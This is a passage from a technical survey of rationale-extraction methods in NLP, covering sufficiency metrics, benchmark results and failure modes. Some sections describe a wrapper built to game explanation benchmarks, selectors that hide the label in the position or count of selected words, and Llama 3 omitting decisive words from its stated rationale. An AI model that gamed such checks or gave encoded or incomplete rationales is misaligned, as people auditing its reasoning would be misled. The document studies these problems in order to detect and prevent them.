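| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector with independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector whose choices depend on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Precision here means the share of selected words that fall in sentences humans labeled as being about the right aspect. High precision is an achievement for a model trained without such labels, but it only shows that the selected words are on topic. In the review with the "ruby red-amber color", the words "from the look of it" would score 100% for appearance, although they contain no opinion. Precision also ignores what the selector left out, such as the beer's limited carbonation. And it doesn't show that the selected words produced the rating. The attention model reached 88.4% for smell even though every other word in the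 review could still influence its prediction. The rationale model's architecture keeps unselected words from the predictor, whatever the precision is.

Dai and Goebel object to scoring rationales by human agreement. They imagine a classifier of radiology reports that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital because of a bias in its training data. A rationale consisting of the hospital's name would differ from any doctor's, but it would be true of the model and would give the reader reason not to rely on the prediction. They prefer to measure the model's accuracy when it can use only a fixed share of the text. But their measure doesn't test whether the words mean anything, and Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that a selector can use even a full stop to signal a positive label.

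Lei and colleagues also ran a test that required no labeled sentences. They searched a forum about the Ubuntu operating system for questions similar to a given one. Searching with the full body of the question gave a ranking score of 53.0 out of 100. A rationale with about 12% of the words did slightly better, at 54.6, presumably because the questions contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The titles that users had written did better still, at 60.0.

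The choice of training reviews probably greatly affected the beer results. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same scheme on the original, correlated reviews. With a small recurrent network that selected 10% of the text, precision was 32.4% for appearance, 44.8% for smell and 24.6% for palate. Other details differ (these models predict positive or negative instead of a rating), so the drop isn't due to correlation alone. Still, most real datasets resemble the correlated reviews more than the filtered ones.

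### Better ways to train the selector

Later researchers first tried to remove the noisy gradient. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced the yes-or-no draw with a draw from a continuous range extending slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. The program sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many words are fully in or fully out. The numbers still vary smoothly with the selector's parameters, so ordinary training works. The researchers could also set the share of text to select in advance, and the program adjusted the penalty until the selector met it. On the filtered beer reviews, precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, up from 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% in their own rerun of the original method.

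They also tested the model on single sentences from movie reviews, with five possible labels from very negative to very positive. It needed about 40% of the words to get near the accuracy of a network that reads the full text (45.8% against 47.4%). The minimum length of a sufficient rationale evidently depends on the task.

According to Dai and Goebel, the standard technique is now one called Gumbel-Softmax. In their version, the predictor receives definite choices of 0 or 1, but when the program computes the adjustments, it treats those choices as if they were the smooth values behind them. Current models usually also replace the charge per word with a charge for missing a target length:

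$$\lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\sum_t z_t - s \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

If $s$ is 0.1, selecting 5% of the text incurs the same penalty as selecting 15%. The length of such a rationale depends mostly on the developer's choice of $s$, so it isn't a reliable sign of how much evidence the model needed.

With these methods, Dai and Goebel trained two BERT networks on movie reviews, one as selector and one as predictor. The pair labeled 91.2% of the reviews correctly using about a tenth of each one's text, compared with 91.4% for a single BERT given the full text. Smaller networks lost more accuracy, as one would expect if weak networks have more trouble with the chicken-and-egg problem. The smallest fell from 87.7% with the full text to 86.3%. When the researchers also trained it to imitate the large model's word selections and predictions, its accuracy rose to 89.2%, higher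 than with the full text.

### Transformers and incomplete rationales

High accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible word choices. Yuan and colleagues found that replacing the small recurrent network in the original scheme with BERT, a transformer, reduced agreement with human annotators on smell. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of human-marked words that the model found, fell from 41.8 to 32.0. Yuan's team attributes the drop to the way transformers mix information between words. By the last layer, each word's representation has absorbed so much context that the representations look alike, and the selector can't easily distinguish useful words from punctuation.

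They remedy this by selecting words earlier. They use the first seven of BERT's twelve layers as the selector and the rest as the predictor, discard irrelevant words in stages, and train the predictor on the full text as well. This doubled the F1 for smell to 64.0. But F1 also depends heavily on how much text the model is set to select. In a separate comparison, the new model's F1 for appearance was 70.0 when it selected about 10% of the text, 89.0 at 20% and 72.9 at 30%. At 10% the model missed almost half of what the annotators had marked, and at 30% much of what it selected was text they had not marked.

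The training objective can also make the selector miss words. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example of a review that calls the food delicious and adds that the writer likes it very much. Either statement is enough to predict a positive label. Once the selector has found one, adding the other barely reduces the error, so training does little to make it select both. Liu and colleagues propose choosing words that produce a strong response inside the network instead of words that reproduce the label, and report better agreement with human annotators than the usual objective gives.

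Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, replace the separate selector and predictor with a single transformer trained both to classify the full text and to score each word's importance for each possible label. They train the scores by fading out the low-scoring words and checking that the transformer still gives the correct label. They also fade out the high-scoring words and check that the label's probability drops, which pushes the model to find all the evidence, not just enough to support the label. These checks change only the scores and don't train the transformer to classify altered texts.

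They also dropped the penalty for switching between selected and unselected words. When the penalty was strong, models tended to avoid switches by selecting either every word or none. Instead, they spread each word's score to its neighbours, a method they had developed in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* for explaining classifiers after training.

On movie reviews, the new model had a classification F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for a model in the style of Lei and colleagues. Removing the words it scored highest lowered its confidence in the correct label by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.21 for the older design. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, the new model classified better and agreed more closely with human annotators, but the older design predicted the label better from the selected words alone.

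The new design also loses the original model's guarantee that words outside the rationale never reach the predictor. Brinner and Zarrieß's transformer uses the full text for every prediction, so one has to test whether the unselected words mattered.

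## What exactly makes a piece of text sufficient for a prediction?

One can test whether the words outside a rationale mattered by changing them and checking whether the prediction changes. One can delete each word, replace it with a random word, or search for the replacement that shifts the prediction most, and a rationale can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Three definitions

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the definitions of sufficiency that researchers use into three kinds. Let $x$ be the text, $S$ the positions of the words in the rationale, and $\bar{S}$ all the other positions. Then $f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ is the model's output for a text that has the words of $x$ at the positions in $S$ and the words of another text $z$ everywhere else. The label, written with $\arg\max_j$, is the class $j$ with the highest output.

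A rationale is a *baseline* sufficient reason if the label stays the same when a fixed filler $z$ replaces every other word:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

Removed words don't have to be replaced with filler. For BERT, the filler is usually the mask symbol, which replaced hidden words during the model's original training.

A *probabilistic* sufficient reason only has to work most of the time. The other words come at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the label must survive with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

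$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \;\Big|\; z_S = x_S\Big] \geq 1-\delta$$

A *robust* sufficient reason has to work every time. No permitted replacement of the other words may change the label:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \quad \text{for every } z \in B(x)$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of permitted variations. Bassan and colleagues use all inputs within a small numerical distance of $x$, which suits images better than words. For a text, a list of words that may fill each gap is easier to picture.

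The three definitions give different results even for "slow but truly great", whose words have weights of −1, 0, +0.5 and +2. Any score above 0 means "positive". In this example, the probabilistic test replaces each word outside the rationale with a word of weight −1 with probability 0.3, and with a word of weight 0 otherwise. The robust test allows each of those words to be replaced by any word with a weight of −1 or more.

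| Rationale | Score with the other words deleted | Chance of keeping the label with random words | Score with the worst words |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 0.5 (positive) | 0.343 | −2.5 (negative) |
| great | 2 (positive) | 0.784 | −1 (negative) |
| truly great | 2.5 (positive) | 1 | 0.5 (positive) |

"Great" keeps the label if at most one of the other three words is bad, because two bad words lower the score to 0. This has probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.784$. So "great" is sufficient if the other words are removed, sufficient with random words at a 75% threshold but not at 95%, and insufficient in the worst case.

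The answer also depends on which replacements are allowed. Suppose the list includes the actor's name with a weight of −2. "Truly great" now fails the robust test, since two copies of the name bring its score down to −1.5. The shortest rationale that passes is "but truly great", which leaves only one gap, so its score can't fall below 0.5. "But" has a weight of 0 and is included only because it fills a place where a word with a negative weight could go.

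A robust sufficient reason stays sufficient when more of the text is added to it, because fewer words are left to vary. Under the baseline definition, adding words can make a sufficient rationale insufficient. For example, "truly" is sufficient by itself, but "slow" and "truly" together score −0.5.

Unlike the 2016 training objective, all three definitions compare the model with itself, so a rationale can be sufficient for a wrong label.

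### Scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A yes-or-no test ignores how confident the model is. Most experiments therefore use two scores from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ on the full text, $r$ the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale:

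$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

For "great", sufficiency is 0.818 − 0.881 = −0.063. A low value is good because it means the model loses little confidence when only the rationale remains. The value is negative because the model is more confident without "slow" than with it. Comprehensiveness is 0.818 − 0.378 = 0.440, where a high value is good because it means the model loses a lot of confidence when the word is removed. "Truly great" does better on both measures, at about −0.11 and 0.55.

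The names and signs are easy to misread when comparing papers, because a *higher* sufficiency score means a *less* sufficient rationale, though some researchers have changed this. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) flip the sign. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) subtract the loss of confidence from 1 and count any gain as zero loss, so "great" would get a perfect 1.

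Many explanation methods give each word an importance score rather than selecting words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also score random words as a necessary baseline. On movie reviews, random words had a sufficiency of 0.330, while words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text, had 0.093. But on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the words with the most attention scored 0.122, the same as random words.

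### Sufficient doesn't mean necessary

A reader who sees "truly" highlighted as sufficient for the label could easily conclude, wrongly, that the label depended on it. Without "truly", the review still scores 1 and is classified as positive with a probability of 0.73, and the word's comprehensiveness is only about 0.09. "Great" is both sufficient and necessary, since deleting it from the full review flips the label.

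Each word is sufficient under the baseline definition, so a sufficient rationale need not be unique either. This also happens in real models. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) examined a neural network's prediction that a beer reviewer liked the aroma. They found three groups of words in the review, with no word in common, that were each sufficient for the prediction. A program that shows only one of these groups gives a true but incomplete answer. A reader who objects to that group might expect the label to change if it were removed, but it may not.

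DeYoung and colleagues note that the passages people mark as rationales also leave out some of the evidence, even though they are usually sufficient to judge the text. For some datasets, the team therefore paid annotators to mark everything relevant.

### The smallest sufficient rationale is hard to find

When several rationales are sufficient, one might ask for the shortest. This is easy to find in a linear model if the other words are deleted, because one can take words in order of how much they add to the score, starting with the largest, until the score is high enough. This method doesn't work for neural networks, where a word's effect on the score depends on the other words. Checking every possible selection of words isn't feasible either, even for a beer review.

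Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, the problem is NP-complete for baseline sufficiency, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as texts get longer. It is harder still for robust sufficiency ($\Sigma_2^P$-complete) and probabilistic sufficiency (NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard). One reason is that even checking a single candidate can be hard. To confirm that a rationale is robust, a program has to establish that no permitted replacement changes the prediction.

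For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, it is also NP-hard to approximate the shortest rationale to within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of words in the text and $\epsilon$ is any positive number. Highlighting the entire text gives a rationale at most $n$ times as long as the shortest. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a result much better than highlighting everything.

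These are worst-case results, and a practical method may find short rationales for most ordinary reviews. But it usually can't show that no shorter one exists. If a program highlights twenty words, twenty may be the minimum, or the search may have missed a sufficient set of four.

### Methods that search for sufficient words

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for rationales that are sufficient in the probabilistic sense. An anchor is a rule such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will predict positive". Its *precision* is the share of altered texts containing those words that get the same label, which they require to be at least 95%. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered texts it applies to. Among rules that are precise enough, they prefer the one with the widest coverage, which tends to be short. The program starts with no words and adds one at a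 time, keeping the candidate that seems most precise and drawing more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart.

Anchors can expose bad behaviour. Given a picture of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", one system answered "dog". The anchor was just the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked, nonsensically, what toenail was paired in a flowchart.

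The altered texts are supposed to be plausible, so Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing each word with a similar one of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the released software instead gives each word outside the anchor an independent 50% chance of being replaced with the token "UNK". On the toy review, this amounts to deleting each of those words half the time. "Great" then has a precision of 1 and "truly" only 0.75, so the software would reject "truly", although it is sufficient when all the other words are gone.

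Lopardo and colleagues also worked out mathematically which words the method picks for simple classifiers, using an idealised version that checks every possible anchor. For a linear classifier with a common way of counting words, it picks those that push hardest towards the label, with extra weight for rare words. This is reassuring, but the method can miss words that occur often. For example, suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" only if it contains both "truly" and "great", and a review has one "truly" and five "greats". A separate coin toss decides whether each word is kept, so at least one "great" remains 97% of the time. "Truly" therefore qualifies as an anchor by itself, and the explanation leaves out "great", even though the classifier would have given the opposite label without it.

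Carter and colleagues' method, *sufficient input subsets*, starts with the full text and repeatedly masks the word whose masking lowers the model's confidence least. Once every word is masked, it restores words in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. The restored words are the first rationale. The method then masks those words permanently and looks for another rationale in the rest of the text, stopping when the remaining words can't bring the confidence up to the threshold. To mask a word, Carter and colleagues replace the numbers that represent it with the average for all words, because they found that using zeros affected predictions more.

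Masking any one word in a set found this way would bring the confidence below the threshold, but a different set may still be shorter. For a 145-word review, the first pass takes up to 10,585 runs of the model, though many can run at the same time.

The stopping rule can make the program miss a word that is sufficient on its own. With a threshold of 0.6, the program finds "great" in the toy review and then stops, because "slow but truly" scores −0.5. It never reaches "truly", which alone gives a probability of 0.62. The method also returns nothing if a fully masked text already gets the label in question. A spam filter treats most messages as harmless by default, so the method could explain why the filter blocked an email but often not why it let one through.

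### Training a model to give sufficient rationales

Bassan and colleagues avoid searching altogether by training the classifier to point out a sufficient rationale as it makes its prediction. In *sufficient subset training*, a single network gives two outputs: the usual label probabilities $h_1(x)$, and a number between 0 and 1 for each word, $h_2(x)$. The words above a cut-off form the rationale $S$. The program then replaces the other words and runs the network a second time. Training minimises

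$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the network if it labels the altered text differently from the full text. The third adds up the numbers in $h_2(x)$, which keeps the rationale short. The kind of sufficiency depends on whether the replacement is a fixed filler, random words, or the output of a search for the most damaging change.

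They tested fillers and random words with BERT on classifying movie reviews and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of the text that each method selected and the percentage of selections that kept the label.

| Method | Reviews: text selected | Label kept with mask symbols | Label kept with random words | SNLI: text selected | Label kept with mask symbols | Label kept with random words |
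|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Trained with mask symbols | 29.0 | 98.1 | 75.7 | 39.0 | 95.9 | 44.8 |
| Trained with random words | 49.7 | 77.7 | 95.7 | 53.7 | 93.1 | 95.4 |

The trained models needed about a thousandth of a second per explanation, whereas Anchors averaged 22 seconds on reviews and 95 on SNLI. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the rationales were long. They covered about half of a review, and on SNLI the model trained with random words highlighted more than half of the two sentences.

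The table also shows that the definitions disagree outside toy examples. On SNLI, rationales from the model trained with mask symbols passed the mask test 96% of the time but the random-word test only 45% of the time. A reader told only that these rationales were "sufficient" wouldn't know which rate to expect.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its models were trained on the kind of altered text used to test them, while anchors and sufficient input subsets were applied to ordinary classifiers that had not been trained on such text.

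### Inputs unlike the training data

The classifier's lack of training on partial texts is a problem for nearly every test of sufficiency. Deleting 90% of a review leaves disconnected words unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. The problem doesn't show up in the toy classifier, because a missing word adds nothing to its sum. A neural network has no such rule, and how it processes the remaining words may have little to do with how it processes a normal text.

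*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose someone uses a sentiment dictionary to train BERT to label single words as positive or negative. They then measure how much the word "great" matters by replacing it with the mask symbol and seeing how far the model's confidence drops. But the training data never included the mask symbol, so the model's output for it depends largely on things like the model's random starting values. The measured importance of "great" therefore depends on them too.

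Researchers give different reasons why this matters. An earlier objection was that nobody can tell whether confidence drops because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model there is nothing to separate, because replacing the words did change the output. They object instead that the explanation is *socially misaligned*, meaning that it gives people a different kind of information than they expect. When people hear that a word was important, they assume this reflects what the model learned from its training data rather than the random numbers it started with.

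The way of removing words makes a difference. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. The mask symbol and a setting that stops the model from attending to the removed words did best. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10 points worse. So, often, was averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words, which is surprising, since those texts should look the most natural. (Accuracy may not be a fair measure in that case, because a fluent replacement can change what the text says.)

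Their remedy is to include such texts in training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label but with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also made rationales look worse. On SNLI, an ordinary model lost no confidence on average when given only the best words found by random search. After the new training, it lost about 15 percentage points. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were misleadingly good, because it is easier to find a few words that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the model hasn't learned to handle such inputs.

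The same experiments cast doubt on some popular methods for finding sufficient words. With equal computing budgets, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. It usually beat Anchors too, though Anchors aims at a different kind of sufficiency. Only a new method, which starts from ten random selections and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the score, consistently beat random search.

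### How to get a good score without a better explanation

Developers can cheat because broken texts are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues showed how by building a wrapper around a BERT classifier. A second BERT network first detects whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. The wrapper sends full texts to the original classifier. It reports complete confidence in the label when given a rationale alone, and zero confidence when the rationale has been removed.

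On movie reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the rationales or the predictions on full reviews. It also raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. A perfect wrapper around the toy classifier would give the word "but" a sufficiency of −0.182 and a comprehensiveness of 0.818, the best possible values for that review.

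Training can unintentionally reward a network that treats altered texts differently from full ones. Sufficient subset training, for example, rewards a network for keeping its label on altered texts, but the objective doesn't require the network to process those texts as it processes full ones. A high score therefore shows that the rationale is sufficient in the chosen sense, but it is weaker evidence that the same words produced the label when the network processed the full text.

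Other repairs change which model is used for the test. One removes the supposedly important words from the training data, trains a new model and measures how much worse it does. Another, EVAL-X, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked texts to judge whether the rationale supports the label. In both cases, the altered texts are no longer unfamiliar to the model being tested. But Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is not the one to be explained, and Hase and colleagues make a similar point about EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues also show that a selector can get a top score from EVAL-X by encoding the label in its choice of words. Training the original classifier on texts with missing words allows the test to use the model being explained, but this has to be done before an explanation is requested, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that it completely removes the influence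 of random starting values.

### The influence of the surrounding text

Even with a well-behaved model, it isn't obvious what we can learn about a rationale from its sufficiency score. The word "great" scores −0.063 in "slow but truly great", +0.043 in "truly great" and −0.150 in "slow but great". The word, its weight and the model's confidence in "great" alone (0.881) are the same each time, so all the variation comes from the rest of the review.

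Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, argue that this is mainly what the score measures, and they propose calling it *contextual impact*. They scored human-marked rationales in six datasets with four small language models. They reasoned that if a good score meant an informative rationale, texts with good scores should be easier to classify, and training that directs models' attention to the marked words should help, but neither prediction held up.

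If anything, the models were right more often when the context added more to their confidence. After the attention training, in the task where it had helped most, BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts where the context added most to its confidence than on the tenth where the context added least or lowered it most. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but 9 for Pythia and only 1 for ModernBERT.

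Part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated. In their worked example, Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. A text can then score very high only if the model assigns the correct label a high probability given the full text, so high-scoring texts will tend to be ones the model classifies correctly. That weakens the result as evidence about how models learn, but it supports the narrower point that the score depends heavily on what surrounds the rationale.

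Sufficiency also depends on the model. The same human rationales had positive scores on average with BERT and negative ones with ModernBERT, which means that the surrounding words tended to raise BERT's confidence and lower ModernBERT's. Deleting those words and masking them gave similar scores, so the method of removal doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Metzner and colleagues tried using the sufficiency score to select training data. Specialists had highlighted 96,679 passages in cancer pathology reports to justify a diagnosis, and the team used these as extra training data for classifiers that identify where a cancer began. If the score measured quality, keeping only passages with good scores should have helped, but the results were inconsistent. For the stronger of two classifiers, the F1 score averaged over the 69 cancer sites was 0.617 with all the passages, 0.620 with a lenient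 cut-off and 0.610 with a strict one. Adding the same number of complete reports instead gave 0.625.

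## Can a short, sufficient rationale hide how the prediction was made?

Rationale models seem to avoid most of the trouble with testing sufficiency. The predictor never receives the unselected words, so nobody has to delete them to see what happens. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) argue that such a model's explanations are automatically *faithful*, meaning that they accurately reflect how it reached its prediction. If the predictor received only "truly great" and output "positive", the label must rest on those two words.

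Jain and colleagues strengthened the case by training the parts separately. In their system, FRESH, an ordinary classifier first learns the task from full texts and is then used only to score each word's importance. An extractor uses these scores to select words, such as the top 30%. A separate predictor then learns the task from the selected words alone. The importance scores don't need to explain the first classifier correctly, because the rationale is meant to explain only the final predictor. On movie reviews, that predictor had an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a network given all of it.

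The argument leaves out the selector, which reads the whole text. Liu and colleagues say rationale models guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, but an unselected word can still change the label by affecting which words the selector picks. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale.

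### One word for positive, two for negative

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to the idea that a short, sufficient rationale must explain the prediction. A selector runs any black-box classifier on the full text, then returns the first word if the label is positive or the first two words if it is negative. A predictor trained to reproduce the label from this selection only has to count the words, so the system can be as accurate as the black box. Every rationale is short and sufficient, but none shows how the black box chose the label.

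For "slow but truly great", the black box gives a score of 1.5, the selector returns "slow", and the predictor outputs "positive". The predictor received only "slow", but a reader would be wrong to think that the word's meaning affected the label.

The 2016 training objective even favours such a code. Once the predictor has learned that one word means "positive", selecting "slow" gives a squared error close to zero and a total objective value of about 0.0009, compared with 0.0070 for "truly great", the best rationale without a code.

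Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the input fully determines the label, and there are no more possible labels than input features (words, in a text). If a selector and a predictor train together with a penalty on length, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor named the digit with 96% accuracy by inferring it from the pixel's position. When given the same pixels, EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

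"Slow" is a suspicious rationale for a positive label, but Zheng and colleagues also describe a selector whose rationales look reasonable. It again runs the black box first, then picks the three words closest to a fixed list of positive words if the label is positive, or negative words if the label is negative. Suppose the toy review also contains the actor's name with a weight of −2, which lowers the score to −0.5, and the selector returns one word instead of three. It returns "slow", and a reader concludes that the classifier labeled the review negative because of the film's pace. The label would have been positive without the actor's name, which the rationale leaves out.

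A developer could train a single network to imitate this two-step selector, and the result would look like any other rationale model. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible enough selector could learn the same behaviour in ordinary training.

### Hidden signals in trained models

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu and colleagues call this problem *degeneration* and illustrate it with a rationale that consists of the first word for one label and the last word for the other. They also show a real case, in which one of their models was given a negative review of a beer that "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". The model, whose selector receives a predicted label as an extra input, returned only ". looks", "no" and "no".

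They expect degeneration to be less common when the model predicts a rating, because ratings give the selector more detailed feedback than a two-way label. When they reran the 2016 method, precision was 90.1% with ratings and 86.1% with positive and negative labels. The original beer experiment used ratings, so it may have been a favourable case.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish two ways in which a rationale can mislead. A *Trojan explanation* carries information in a form that readers don't expect, such as the position of the words or the number of commas. With a *dominant selector*, the predictor may use the words as a reader would, but the selector has already determined the label on other grounds. In their example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed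 that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label and passes "disappointed" to the predictor. To a reader, the model seems to have innocently misinterpreted one word, but its prediction actually came from a prejudice about Iran.

To look for Trojans, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a rationale model's decisions from the pattern of selected positions, without the words themselves. On movie reviews, it correctly predicted 69% of the decisions of a model in the style of Lei and colleagues and 54% of FRESH's, where chance is 50%. On news articles with four possible topics, it correctly predicted 41% and 35%, where chance is 25%. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern. Part of the accuracy above chance could have another explanation, for example if reviewers tend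 to put praise and complaints in different places.

Liu and colleagues show that a predictor can easily learn from meaningless selections. They had the selector pick about 10% of each beer review at random and trained a predictor on the selected words. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only 58% on the same selections. But it did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised chance patterns in the training data. A selector can only produce a code that works on new texts if it can classify those texts itself.

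### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. Let $v$ be the selected positions, $x_v = a$ the fact that the text has the words $a$ there, and $E_v = 1$ the fact that the selector picked exactly those positions. An explanation is *encoding* if, for more than a negligible share of texts,

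$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The right side is the probability of a label $y$ given the words alone. The left side is also conditioned on the selector having chosen them. Suppose a third of all reviews that begin with "slow" are positive. Among those for which Zheng and colleagues' selector returns only "slow", nearly all are positive, so the selector's choice gives information about the label beyond the word. Similarly, "disappointed" also occurs in positive reviews ("not disappointed"), but the selector picks it only after predicting a negative label.

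If the two sides are equal, the reader can take the words at face value. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property.

The definition also covers subtler cases, in which a rationale leaves out the words that determine which other words matter. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence either confirmed this or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model for a label and all the words it had based the label on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it picked the right adjective ("hollow" when the second sentence confirmed the first, "resplendent" when it called for a swap) but left out the second sentence. Each of these rationales looks fine by itself, and a reader would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered.

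### Can people learn what the selector does?

If a hidden selector is the problem, users could try to learn its habits. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they can, using single sentences from movie reviews, each labeled with one of five classes. They trained one model with Bastings and colleagues' method and another with Lei and colleagues' method. Each model selected about a quarter of the words, and their accuracies were 47.3% and 43.3%, respectively.

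The researchers then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time, for example changing "story" to "narrative". They used BERT to generate 30 words that fit the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to remove those with a different meaning. Graduate students checked 100 of the changes and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment. In all 91, they thought the original rationale still supported the prediction.

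When replacing a word left the model's label the same, it still changed the rationale in 33.5% of cases for the Bastings-style model and 22.6% for the Lei-style model. In the Bastings-style model, over 70% of the changes in which words were selected involved words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. In the Lei-style model, 78.3% involved the replaced word itself.

These figures don't show that either model was hiding a decision. A text can have several sufficient rationales, and a small change may make the selector switch from one to another. Most of the altered rationales differed by a single word. The Bastings-style model can also select a word partially, and the researchers counted any partial selection, so some of the changes may have been tiny.

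The user study addresses the question more directly. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. For each of 20 new sentence pairs, they then chose which of two patterns of highlights was the real one. They got 45 of 80 answers right, and guessing would give about 40. The study was small and the task was hard, and the result can't rule out a slight ability to predict the selector. But the participants clearly hadn't learned its rules, and one of them reported "lots of guessing".

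### Requiring comprehensive rationales

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to control what the selector leaves behind. They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and they train the selector to make it fail. If $R$ is the rationale, $R^c$ the rest of the text and $H$ the uncertainty about the label $Y$, the condition is

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h$$

for some margin $h$. This is a version of comprehensiveness built into training. It rules out the one-word code, because nearly all the evidence is still in the rest of the review.

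Adding the third network to training partly solved the problem. On sentences about a beer's appearance, the model whose selector receives a predicted label was 87.0% accurate without the third network, but a separate network reached 85.8% using only the unselected words. With the third network, accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6%, and the model's own accuracy fell to 85.3%. People who saw only the unselected words guessed the label correctly 58% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original design.

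Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector can return all the relevant words and still include its one- or two-word signal at the start. The predictor can then read the signal and ignore the rest. They add that this trick is harder to notice because the longer rationale looks much more reasonable. So comprehensiveness can ensure that the rationale contains the evidence, but not that the predictor used it.

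### Keeping the predictor from learning a code

A selector can hide the prediction in a code only if the predictor learns to decode it. Jethani and colleagues therefore train the predictor on random selections, which contain no code to learn, and then train the selector to find features that this predictor can use. Their method, REAL-X, reached 93.8% accuracy on the digits, and still reached 86.7% when the selected pixels were evaluated with EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared its selections on chest X-rays with those of three other methods and nearly always ranked REAL-X first. FRESH lacks this protection because its predictor is trained on the extractor's own selections.

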